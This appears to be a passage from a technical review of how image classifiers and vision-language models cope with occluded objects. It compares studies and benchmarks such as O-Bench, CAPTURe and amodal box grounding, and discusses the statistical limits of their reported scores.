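Large black areas evidently disrupt ResNet50 even when they cover nothing, so missing information can't be the main reason for its sharp drop in accuracy. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square. The whole scene was still visible, and DeiT-S scored 62.9 per cent, but ResNet50 scored only 5.4 per cent. The first experiment therefore makes ResNet50 look worse at handling occlusion than it is.

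The result for transformers is also less general than it looks, because blacking out random squares rarely hides all of one part of an object. If ten of the 196 squares show a dog's head, blacking out 80 per cent of the squares at random hides all ten only about 10 per cent of the time. A cushion in front of the head hides all ten while covering just 5 per cent of the image, and the model may then name the cushion instead of the dog.

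Naseer and colleagues' own results show that the arrangement of the hidden areas matters. When they blacked out much larger blocks, each one sixteenth of the image, the transformers lost much of their lead. They also used a second network to estimate which squares belonged to the foreground. Removing half of the information in either the foreground or the background lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, compared with 6 points for removing half of all squares at random. They note that half of the foreground information may lie in only a tenth of the pixels.

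Zhu, Tang and Yuille (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, had already concluded that a model that can handle plain masks may still fail with real occluders. Kassaw and colleagues' results on natural occlusion support this. Transformers scored highest of the models they compared, only modestly below people, but they also led when nothing was hidden. All the models lost accuracy at about the same rate as occlusion increased. The convolutional network VGG-16, for instance, fell from 75.5 per cent on fully visible objects to 67.4 and then 55.4 at the two levels of occlusion. CompositionalNet, designed specifically for occluded objects, scored lowest at every level.

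The images are less varied than their number suggests, since many are frames of the same object in the same video. Still, the comparison does not show the huge transformer advantage that appeared with black squares. The exception was diffuse occlusion, where the object is visible through the holes in something like a fence or foliage. This impaired the models much more than people, and convolutional networks most of all.

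### Snow is worse than bars

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested how the pattern of occlusion affects contrastive models. They collected photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle and covered parts of them in grey. The patterns were a panel sliding in from the left, six vertical bars, randomly chosen cells of a 10 by 10 grid, streaks of rain, and snow made of dots 1 to 3 pixels wide. They increased the covered share of the image from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5.

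The normalised area under the curve (NAUC) summarises each curve as the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion divided by the accuracy on clear images. In an invented example, a model scores 80 per cent on clear images, 60 when half of the image is covered and 10 when all of it is. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average accuracy of 52.5 per cent, so the NAUC is 52.5/80, or about 66 per cent. Like other robustness measures, NAUC gives random guessing a perfect score, so it should be read alongside the accuracy on clear images.

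These are some of the results. CLIPA and PE-Core are later models of the CLIP type with different training methods.

| Model | Clear images | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 34.8 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 72.2 |
| CLIP, transformer (ViT-B/16) | 34.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 54.5 | 74.8 |
| CLIPA-H, 336-pixel input | 65.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
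| PE-Core-L, 336-pixel input | 81.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| PE-Core-G, 448-pixel input | 88.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |

The first column shows accuracy, and the others show NAUC. Snow and rain were usually the most damaging. With about 80 per cent of the image covered, PE-Core-L's accuracy fell by 21.6 points to roughly 59 per cent with bars, and by 60.2 points to roughly 21 per cent with rain.

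The size of the pieces seems to matter more than whether they are scattered. The grid cells are also scattered, but each is about 22 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, and the later models' results for them resemble those for bars. Bars that cover half of a 336-pixel image leave gaps 28 pixels wide, enough for two whole 14-pixel patches, while snow that covers half of the image damages practically every patch. Naseer and colleagues also found that accuracy fell further when they blacked out individual pixels than when they blacked out squares with the same total area.

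The type of occlusion also helps explain why studies of network design disagree. The two original CLIP models in the table had identical accuracy on clear images, but the transformer's NAUC was 22 points higher under snow and less than 3 points higher with the sliding panel. Whole objects blocking one another are more like the panel, which may be why Kassaw and colleagues found no special transformer advantage with natural occlusion.

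Natural photographs provide some further evidence that fragmented objects are harder to recognise. Yun and Yang cut out the visible parts of occluded COCO objects, put them on a white background and had CLIP choose among 80 categories. CLIP named 34.0 per cent of objects correctly when the visible part was in one piece and 21.1 per cent when it was in several. But the fragmented objects may also have had less of their area visible, so fragmentation might not explain the whole gap.

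Small differences in the table are unreliable because the test set has only about 540 photographs and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once. They attribute PE-Core's advantage over CLIPA to better training and say that the two models have the same input size. But in their main comparison, PE-Core-L takes 336-pixel images and the CLIPA model takes 224-pixel ones. CLIPA-H gives a fairer comparison because it also takes 336-pixel images. PE-Core-L has about half as many parameters as CLIPA-H, yet it matched CLIPA-H under snow and beat it by 9 points with bars, so training probably does make a difference.

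### What a linear probe does to robustness

Van Woerden and colleagues also adapted a smaller CLIPA model to the vehicles. A linear probe leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output, while full fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder. The probe raised accuracy on clear images from 55.6 per cent to 88.0 according to the abstract, but the results table and main text give 84.0. Under snow, NAUC fell from 54.0 to 36.0.

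This looks like a serious loss of robustness, but part of the fall comes from dividing by a higher clear-image score. Multiplying NAUC by that score recovers the average accuracy:

| Version of CLIPA-L | Clear images | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow | NAUC, all patterns | Average accuracy, all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 36.2 |
| Linear probe | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 57.7 | 48.5 |
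| Full fine-tuning | 93.3 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 58.7 |

The probe made no difference to accuracy averaged over all amounts of snow. It improved accuracy on clear images but reduced it at some heavier snow levels. When snow covered 30 per cent of the image, for example, the probed model scored 43.1 per cent and the unadapted model 49.1 per cent.

The fully fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the unadapted model at every level of snow, even though its robustness score (NAUC) was lower. Van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge that the lower score follows from how they define robustness. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for use in snow.

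### Language or more training data?

*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people and 24 models on the same ImageNet photographs, partly covered with randomly placed circles. Between 7 and 100 per cent of each image remained visible. Both groups sorted the images into 16 categories, such as dog and car. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut off further visual processing.

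People and models all did well on the uncovered photographs. When objects were partly hidden, the VLMs did best, exceeding human accuracy, while most models trained on images alone did much worse. Tousi and colleagues present the accuracies in a chart without exact figures, so the size of the VLMs' lead is uncertain.

VLMs and vision-only models also made different mistakes. VLMs confused dogs with bears and trucks with cars, as people tend to do. Many vision-only models kept answering "clock" or "bottle" whatever the photograph showed, apparently because the circular masks resembled parts of those objects. But even the two VLMs with the most human-like confusions agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another.

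Tousi and colleagues suggest that VLMs use linguistic context to infer the hidden parts. But the VLMs in this test were CLIP-style image encoders with an added classifier and received no text, so language could have helped only by shaping what the encoders had learned earlier.

The amount of training data is an equally plausible explanation. The vision-only models fall into three groups, trained on 1.28 million, 14 million and more than 100 million images. CLIP-style models also trained on more than 100 million images, and two of those in the study used a collection of about 2 billion captioned images. One vision-only model from the largest group also beat people, so captions aren't necessary for this level of performance, although they may still help.

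Van Woerden and colleagues' comparison of PE-Core-L with CLIPA-H supports the same conclusion. Both learned from captioned images, yet one handled bars much better, so something other than the presence of language must explain the difference. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to train two encoders of the same design on the same photographs, one with captions and one without.

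The claim that VLMs outperform people also depends on people having only a fifth of a second to look. Kassaw and colleagues gave people about an hour for 200 images, or 18 seconds each, and they scored slightly higher on average than the best vision-only classifiers. The two studies used different models and occluders, but people's performance after such a brief look is a poor measure of how recognisable an object is from its visible parts.

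*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that people can still read written characters after researchers disrupt the characters' structure, while VLMs' performance collapses. It attributes the collapse to the models' lack of knowledge about how characters divide into parts. This result is hard to reconcile with a general benefit from language, because training on language might be expected to help most with text.

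### An early attempt at a remedy

In *OCC-MLLM*, Qiu and Di (2024) proposed giving a multimodal language model a second image encoder that reconstructs the hidden object in three dimensions. The model would blend this encoder's vectors with those from CLIP. To train and test it, they assembled 600,000 image-text pairs about hand-held objects, with roughly a quarter of the object hidden on average.

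When asked what the object was, GPT-4V answered correctly 3.6 per cent of the time. Qiu and Di fine-tuned MiniGPT4-V2, an open model, on the dataset, and it scored 32.1 per cent. The three-dimensional encoder, trained to classify the objects, scored 51.9 per cent on its own. Qiu and Di had not yet tested the combined model they propose.

These figures are weak evidence that three-dimensional reconstruction helps. GPT-4V wasn't trained on the dataset's categories, and the three-dimensional encoder was a classifier that didn't have to write an answer. The models also weren't tested with the hand removed, so the errors may have little to do with occlusion. Fine-tuning didn't improve results consistently. On yes-or-no questions about shape, MiniGPT4-V2 scored 5 points below GPT-4V for "round" and 9 below for "long", but 6 above for "thin".

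A 2025 successor, *OCC-MLLM-CoT-Alpha*, combines a VLM with a 3D reconstruction model and trains the VLM to reason in steps. It reports improvements of 14.6 to 17.0 per cent over several models in one setting and 3.6 to 10.7 per cent in another. These tests also used hand-held objects, so they don't show whether the method would help with a cyclist behind a parked car.

Yun and Yang filled in the missing part of the picture before CLIP classified it. This raised accuracy from 34.0 to 45.1 per cent for objects visible in one piece and from 21.1 to 40.0 per cent for those visible in several pieces. However, a VLM had first named the object for the image generator, so some of the gain may have come from the VLM's guess. An older method that received no category name still reached 43.4 and 31.2 per cent, which suggests that completing the picture itself helps.

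## Can models tell that an object is hidden and work out the rest?

In a photograph, a cereal box might hide a teapot's spout and half of its body but leave the lid and handle in view. A model that answers "teapot" has recognised the object from its visible part. The answer doesn't show whether the model noticed that a part was hidden, because the lid and handle could suggest "teapot" even if it hadn't.

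To test whether a model detects that part of the teapot is hidden, a researcher could ask if anything covers it. Amodal completion also requires working out the hidden part. Nothing sticks out on the far side of the cereal box, so the spout must end behind it, and a person can use this to estimate the teapot's full length. A model could name the teapot correctly and still fail at both tasks. It could also use general knowledge of teapots to answer that this one has a spout, without completing the object. A good test of completion therefore has to ask about something that depends on the particular picture.

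### How O-Bench hides a known object

O-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2025, tests all of this except naming. They started with SA-1B photographs that showed the whole target, so that they would know exactly what lay behind each occluder. They used depth estimates to find objects with nothing in front of them, and dropped targets that were very large, very small or cut off by the edge of the frame.

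GPT-4o then suggested an object that could plausibly appear in each scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. Software pasted the object into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result. This produced 40,000 images from 20,000 targets. People checked the images twice and kept 1,365. Every image contains a pasted object, but the object doesn't always cover the target, so a model can't get the answer just by spotting something artificial.

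The 4,588 questions belong to five tasks:

- **Relationship:** does one named object partly hide another? An example is whether a sailboat partly covers a modern building.
- **Noticing:** is the target partly hidden? The question doesn't mention a possible occluder.
- **Description:** which of four similar descriptions fits the complete object? The options differ mainly in the hidden part.
- **Reasoning:** what follows from the complete object and its surroundings? The question about the truck's 12 tyres is one of these.
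- **Hidden share:** which of four ranges, each 5 percentage points wide, contains the occlusion rate?

The questions refer to objects by short names, 2.1 words long on average, to avoid giving away what the hidden part looks like. These are some of the scores:

| | Relationship | Noticing | Description | Reasoning | Hidden share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 89.6 |
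| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 32.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 32.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 41.8 | 30.4 | 51.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 73.2 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 41.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.5 | 70.9 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 30.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |

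Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 22 models on O-Bench but trailed people by 27 points. The human figures come from three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions. No O-Bench scores for 2026 models appear to have been published, so the gap may have changed.

That gap slightly overstates the difference in completion ability because it includes the hidden-share task. This task also requires measuring areas, so a model could picture the whole van correctly and still be unable to tell 12 per cent from 17. The 22 models averaged 27.3 per cent on it, barely above chance. Without this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average about 70 per cent and people about 92, a gap of 23 points.

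### A bias towards "not occluded"

On the noticing task, 15 of the 22 models scored 57 per cent or less, and seven of those scored below 50. Most of the open models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden targets as partly hidden. The open models also tended to underestimate how much was hidden, with 61.1 per cent of their errors on the hidden-share task being too low. Random errors would be too low half of the time if the correct range were equally likely to be in any of the four positions.

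Liu and colleagues describe this as excessive caution, meaning that the models tend to miss occlusions rather than report ones that aren't there. Another possible explanation is training on captions. The caption for a truck is usually just "a truck" whether or not a lamp post covers part of it, so a model gets little practice in telling whole trucks from partly hidden ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

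The bias also makes accuracy on the two yes-or-no tasks hard to interpret. A model that leans towards "no" can score below 50 per cent on the noticing task only if more than half of the targets are partly hidden, or if it does worse than guessing for some other reason. If 65 per cent of the targets are partly hidden, for example, a model that always answers "no" scores 35 per cent and one that always answers "yes" scores 65 per cent.

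On the relationship task, always answering "no" would be the better strategy. The program that wrote the questions randomly swapped the names of the two objects, so "yes" should be correct about half as often. With the same 65 per cent, always answering "no" would score about 67 per cent and always answering "yes" about 33.

Some of the real results fit this pattern. Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, a model from ByteDance, scored 73.1 per cent on relationships but 42.9 on noticing, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 52.5 on relationships and 70.9 on noticing. Part of the difference between these models could therefore come from how readily they say "yes". People scored about 97 per cent on both tasks, which they couldn't have done by always giving the same answer. Reporting accuracy separately for hidden and complete targets, then averaging the two, would remove most of this problem.

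### More occlusion, larger models and longer reasoning

The 22 models' average accuracy on the description task fell from 57.3 per cent when less than 20 per cent of the object was hidden to 36.8 per cent when at least 40 per cent was. After correcting for guessing among four options, the share of questions that the models could work out fell from about 43 to 16 per cent. In one picture, something covers 44 per cent of a sign with a wheelchair symbol, and only one model chose the right description of the whole sign.

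The lightly and heavily covered targets are different objects, though, so occlusion may not explain the whole fall. Large occluders might more often be in front of certain kinds of target. Liu and colleagues had ten placements of every occluder but kept only one. Keeping several would have let them test the same object at different occlusion rates.

Larger models did better only up to a point. InternVL3 improved from 46.0 per cent with 14 billion parameters to 51.2 with 38 billion, then scored 51.0 with 78 billion. Qwen2.5-VL went from 42.3 per cent with 7 billion to 48.3 with 32 billion and 47.1 with 72 billion. The researchers suspect that the image encoder becomes the limit. InternVL3's improvement coincided with a change to an encoder 20 times as large, but its language model also more than doubled in size. Qwen2.5-VL's 6-point gain counts against a simple version of this explanation,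 because the Qwen models use the same encoder at different sizes, as Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EGM*.

Reasoning before answering added about 5 points. The researchers switched it on and off for three models:

| Model | Noticing, without | Noticing, with | Description, without | Description, with | Average, without | Average, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.6 | 76.9 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 59.6 |
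| Claude Opus 4 | 43.5 | 51.4 | 55.4 | 60.1 | 46.0 | 51.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 43.2 | 48.5 |

With reasoning, all three models gained 4 to 8 points on each task that requires the complete object. On the noticing task, reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other two models rose from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Those two may have become better at detecting occlusion, or may only have answered "no" less often.

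### What O-Bench leaves out

O-Bench provides little evidence about how models handle small, partly hidden objects, such as a cyclist half hidden behind a distant car. The researchers removed very small targets at the start, and later rejected images in which so much of the target was covered that people couldn't recognise it. The benchmark's mix of light and heavy occlusion follows that of COCOA-cls, a set of real photographs in which light occlusion is the most common. The average score therefore mostly reflects performance on large, recognisable objects with a modest part hidden.

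The occluders are also synthetic. People removed images with blurred edges or implausible sizes, but the pasted objects may still stand out more than real occluders, so real scenes could be harder than those in O-Bench. Each image has only one possible occluder, whereas a bicycle in a full rack may be behind several others.

The description task may also have a shortcut. Annotators made its wrong options by slightly changing the correct description. If each wrong option changes a different detail, the correct one has the most in common with the other three, and a model could pick it without seeing the picture. In the example with the sign, the annotators avoided this by using every combination of two shapes and two styles. Testing the models without images would show how many questions have this problem.

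### Counting objects behind a box

O-Bench tests models on the missing part of a single object, whereas CAPTURe, which Pothiraj and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICCV conference, tests them on completely hidden objects. A black box covers part of a regular pattern, such as a grid of cups, and the model has to count all the cups, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. The prompt mentions the box, so CAPTURe doesn't test whether a model notices occlusion by itself.

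The real set has 924 photographs of 92 kinds of object. Each photograph shows an average of 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box. The synthetic set has 1,250 drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in rectangles, triangles or circles. Each drawing has an average of 10 objects, 2.7 of them hidden. Every image also has a version without the box.

If the true number is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, the error is

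100 × |*y* − *ŷ*| / (*y* + *ŷ*),

averaged over all images. In one photograph of 16 cups, GPT-4o answered 21, which gives an error of 5/37, or 13.5 per cent, even though the answer was 31 per cent too high. A reply without a usable number counts as 100 per cent. Lower scores are better:

| | Real, no box | Real, with box | Synthetic, no box | Synthetic, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 3.79 | – | 0.92 |
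| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 5.90 | 9.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18.96 | 29.33 | 6.63 | 11.74 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 23.48 | 25.96 | 16.91 | 18.07 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23.84 | 30.08 | 17.06 | 19.00 |
| Molmo-7B | 25.90 | 32.49 | 8.40 | 17.73 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.17 | 32.90 | 16.44 | 17.57 |
| Average of the models | 21.95 | 27.59 | 11.89 | 15.64 |

All six models did worse with the box, but most of their error was there without it. On the photographs, their average error was 22 per cent with every object in view, and the box added less than 6 points. So for these models, CAPTURe is mainly a test of counting. Three students who didn't know the task answered 100 questions from each set and made few errors, even with the box.

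A small increase doesn't prove that a model worked out what was behind the box, because errors can cancel. For example, a model might count 20 cups in a photograph of 16. If a box then hides four of the cups, the same overcounting might lead it to report 16, which is the correct total even though the model ignored the hidden cups.

A better comparison is with a method that counts every visible object and no hidden ones. Based on the average numbers of objects, its error would be about 13 per cent on the photographs and 16 per cent on the drawings. No model had a lower error on the photographs. Only GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did on the drawings, which is some evidence that they included hidden objects in their counts. Pothiraj and colleagues made a similar comparison with CountGD, a specialised model that counts visible objects. On 149 photographs that CountGD hadn't trained on, its error with the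 box was 10.34 per cent, lower than that of any VLM they compared it with.

The models' errors on the drawings grew with the number of hidden objects and depended less on the total number of objects. Failure to recognise the pattern explains only part of this. Four of the models correctly identified an arrangement as a rectangle, a triangle or a circle 80 per cent of the time without the box and 69 per cent with it, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

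### Telling the model what is missing

To find out where the errors came from, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three models extra information about the photographs. They provided text coordinates for either the visible objects or all the objects, including the hidden ones. In a separate test, they used an image generator to fill in the region behind the box.

| Error | Box only | Visible coordinates | All coordinates | Filled-in image |
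|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.75 | 9.20 | 2.93 | 15.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.33 | 17.70 | 9.62 | 22.64 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.90 | 25.13 | 17.48 | 31.12 |
| Average | 25.66 | 17.34 | 10.01 | 23.22 |

Giving the models a list of the visible objects' coordinates cut the average error by about 8 points, and adding the hidden objects cut it by another 7. The remaining 10 points can't come from occlusion, because by then the models only had to count the entries in the list. GPT-4o could nearly do that, but InternVL2 could not. When the list included only visible objects, GPT-4o's error fell below the 13 per cent that a perfect count of those objects would give, so it must have inferred some of the hidden ones. The other two models still did worse than they would have by only counting the list.

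Coordinates also change the task, because a model that reads positions at 59, 219, 356 and 522 pixels can work out the spacing by arithmetic, without relating shapes in a picture. The gain from giving models the visible objects' coordinates therefore comes partly from better counting and partly from an easier way to find the pattern. Using an image generator to fill in the hidden region helped less, and made GPT-4o slightly worse. The generator sometimes failed to continue the pattern, so an accurate picture of the hidden region might still help.

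Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Through Occlusion*, criticised CAPTURe for using mostly regular arrangements, which are rare in natural scenes. They added occluders to images from two existing counting datasets that also contain irregular arrangements. They also extended CountGD with a module that estimates what the encoder's output would have been without the occluder. During training, one copy of the encoder processes the unoccluded image, and the module learns to reproduce that copy's output for the covered region.

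In November 2025, they reported an average counting error 28.79 per cent lower than earlier methods on CAPTURe's photographs. But their model receives a mask marking the covered region, and they measure error differently, so the result isn't comparable with the VLM scores above. Irregular scenes raise another problem, which CAPTURe avoids. If a box covers part of a random pile of coins, the picture doesn't determine how many coins are behind it. A model can learn to assume that the pile is equally dense behind the box, but its count may then be a reasonable guess and still be wrong.

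No results for 2026 VLMs on CAPTURe appear to have been published. The August 2026 survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* says that the best VLMs often match specialised counting models when prompted to locate each object first. This should reduce the error on visible objects, but it's less clear how it would help with those behind the box, which the model can't locate without first working out the pattern.

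### Which object is in front?

TreeBench, the benchmark in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, has a category called "contact and occlusion". Its questions identify or distinguish objects in crowded photographs by how they touch, cover or cast shadows on one another. A model has to work out which object is in front but usually doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden part.

In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9 per cent in this category, OpenAI's o3 and InternVL3-78B each scored 61.0, GPT-4o scored 48.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.0. Each score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, so the category probably has 41 questions. A score of 60 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is too wide to rank the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also wrote the first drafts of the questions, though experts corrected or replaced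 them.

Zooming in seems to help with these questions. *Focus When Necessary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 41.5 per cent from the whole image, 53.7 with HiDe's crops, and 48.8 with the paper's own method, which zooms only when the model's first answer is uncertain. The gains are about five questions for HiDe and three for the paper's method. TreeBench's targets are small, and a closer view may show where one object's edge crosses another. HiDe doesn't help with every kind of question, since it lowered the same model's average over the whole benchmark from 43.0 to 41.7 per cent.

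### Drawing a box around the whole object

In January 2026, Zhan and colleagues published a test of completion without multiple-choice options. In their amodal grounding task, a model reads a description of an object and gives the coordinates of a box around all of it, including the hidden part. One such object is a sheet of pink paper partly under a mobile phone. They built the test from COCO-Amodal, a set of photographs in which people had outlined complete objects, and used a commercial VLM to write the descriptions. The test has 11,261 examples in 2,474 images.

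An answer is correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table compares the results with the same models' average scores on RefCOCO, where models draw an ordinary box around an object.

| Model | Ordinary box | Box around the whole object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | about 91 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 88 | 71.4 |
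| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 | 40.1 | 24.7 |

GPT-5 scored only 24.7 per cent at completing objects, but it is also poor at drawing ordinary boxes. The Qwen, Gemini and GPT models all scored between 11 and 17 points lower on this task than on RefCOCO, although their scores on this task range from 25 to 74 per cent. Their ranking therefore reflects their general skill with coordinates at least as much as their ability to infer hidden parts. InternVL3-78B drew ordinary boxes as well as any model in the table but scored 40 points lower on this task. The two tests use different photographs and descriptions, so none of these differences measures the effect of occlusion alone.

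The pass mark of 0.5 is also generous. Suppose a dog fills a box 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a sofa hides 60 pixels of the width at one end. A box around the visible part covers 140 by 100 pixels, so it scores 0.7 and passes, although the model has inferred nothing about the hidden part. A box around the visible part fails only when it covers half of the full box or less. Scoring the visible boxes themselves would give a useful baseline, and a stricter pass mark would also help.

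Zhan and colleagues then trained smaller models on explanations that included the occluder's name, a description of the complete object and the direction in which to extend the box. InternVL3-8B rose from 62.0 to 73.5 per cent and Qwen3-VL-2B from 66.5 to 73.4. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 73.9, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-2B. The test itself may be keeping these different models at nearly the same score, perhaps because some descriptions fit more than one object or because annotators had to guess the hidden outlines. The training examples came partly from the same dataset as the test, so the models may also have learned how far its annotators tend to extend an object.

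Models seem to have particular difficulty with the size of partly hidden objects. A model may correctly predict that a dog behind a sofa has hind legs but not how far they extend. When Yun and Yang used multimodal language models to guide an image generator, the models' predictions about hidden regions were often inaccurate, especially for the size of the complete object. This agrees with the near-chance scores on O-Bench's hidden-share task.

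Researchers could instead have a system draw the hidden part and compare the drawing with the original object, but the result is hard to score. According to *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* (2025), common measures of image similarity can give an incomplete object a better score than a complete one. For example, a drawing with a plausible tail in the wrong position may differ more from the original than a drawing with no tail. The paper proposes having a multimodal language model judge whether the object is complete and makes sense. The model would need to notice missing parts, and most of the models tested in O-Bench were poor at this.

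## What can these scores show about robustness?

A claim about robustness requires at least two scores, one for objects in clear view and one for the same objects made small, blurred or partly hidden. Chance, a faulty answer key or clues elsewhere in the picture can shift either score, so the measured drop may differ from the model's real loss of ability. Even an accurate measurement may hold only for the benchmark's own pictures and questions, so it may not predict how well the model would work in a robot.

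### How far chance can move a score

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy on questions of that kind is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 90 per cent on V\*Bench's 191 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If two models both score around 90 per cent, the margin for the difference between them is about 6 points, assuming the scores are independent.

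The scores aren't unrelated, because both models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. If model A is right on *b* questions that model B gets wrong, and B is right on *c* questions that A gets wrong, A leads by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

In an invented example, A answers 160 of the 191 questions correctly and B answers 150, a lead of 5.2 points. If 12 questions are answered correctly only by A and 2 only by B, the interval for the lead runs from 1.5 to 9.0 points, so A is probably better. If those counts are 25 and 15, the scores are the same, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 11.7 points and the lead could be chance. A results table that gives only the two scores doesn't show which case applies.

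Some published gains on V\*Bench are too small to pass this test. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points for two search models, which correspond to three and four extra correct answers. Even if no right answer became wrong, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and four would an eighth of the time. The paper's overall case is stronger because scores also rose on HR-Bench and VisualProbe.

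A model's score can also change from one run of a test to the next. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that this difference can exceed the reported gap between two models. In an extreme case, *Visual Parallel Search* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) gave one Qwen model with 9 billion parameters a zoom tool and ran it on V\*Bench three times. The model answered 151, 156 and 136 of the 191 questions correctly (71 to 82 per cent). In the worst run, 18 searches failed and counted as wrong. Averaging many runs would reduce this noise, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

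### Rotated options and unfinished answers

HR-Bench presents each of its 200 questions four times, moving the options round by one place each time so that the correct answer appears once in every position. A model that picks the first option whenever it can't work out the answer will get one of the four versions right. If it did this on every question, its ordinary accuracy over all 800 versions would be 25 per cent. Under CircularEval, a stricter rule that counts a question as correct only if all four versions are right, it would score zero.

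Tao and colleagues report both scores for Qwen models with a zoom tool alone and with zoom plus a grid search, in which copies of the model inspect separate tiles of the image and report what they find.

| Model and tools | 4K, ordinary | 4K, strict | 8K, ordinary | 8K, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, zoom only | 73.6 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 40.2 |
| 4B, grid and zoom | 78.6 | 59.0 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| 9B, zoom only | 82.0 | 65.3 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
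| 9B, grid and zoom | 84.0 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 62.0 |
| 27B, zoom only | 88.8 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 78.8 |
| 27B, grid and zoom | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 79.3 |

Guessing explains only part of the drop from the ordinary score to the strict one. If the smallest model with both tools had worked out some of the 4K answers and guessed evenly on the rest, an ordinary score of 78.6 would correspond to a strict score of about 72, but its actual strict score was 59. It still got about half of the versions right on the questions it failed under the strict rule.

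Tao and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the order of the options. However, the model also searched the image afresh for each version, and they note that repeated runs of the same question often disagree because a different first crop leads to a different answer. Asking each question four times with the options in the same order would show how much of the fall in score comes from changing the order.

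The choice of rule also changes how much an improvement appears to help. On the 4K images, the grid search raised the smallest model's score by 5 points under the ordinary rule and by almost 11 under the strict one. The largest model gained 1.3 points under the ordinary rule and 0.4 under the strict one.

Four versions of one question provide less evidence than four different questions. A score of 84 per cent on 800 independent questions would have a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the 800 were instead four versions each of 200 questions, and the four were always right or wrong together, the margin would be 5.1 points. Tao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole questions, which gives an interval of 1.5 to 6.8 points for a 4.2-point gain from fine-tuning. Many researchers are less careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites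 a recent finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

Leaving out unfinished answers can reverse a ranking. One model that Tao and colleagues trained finished 720 of the 800 versions and got 657 right, or 91 per cent of those it finished. An earlier version of the model finished 789 and got 676 right, or 86 per cent. The later model would rank higher on finished answers alone, although it got fewer right. If searches for small or hidden objects are more likely to run out of time, leaving out the unfinished ones would also hide some of the drop in accuracy that a robustness test should measure.

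### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A model can lose marks because the answer key is wrong or the question has more than one reasonable answer. Tao and colleagues' scoring software left out two V\*Bench questions as ambiguous. In one of them, whether something is on the left or the right depends on whose viewpoint the reader adopts. Wu and Xie's volunteers answered every question about position correctly, so they evidently read this one as its author intended.

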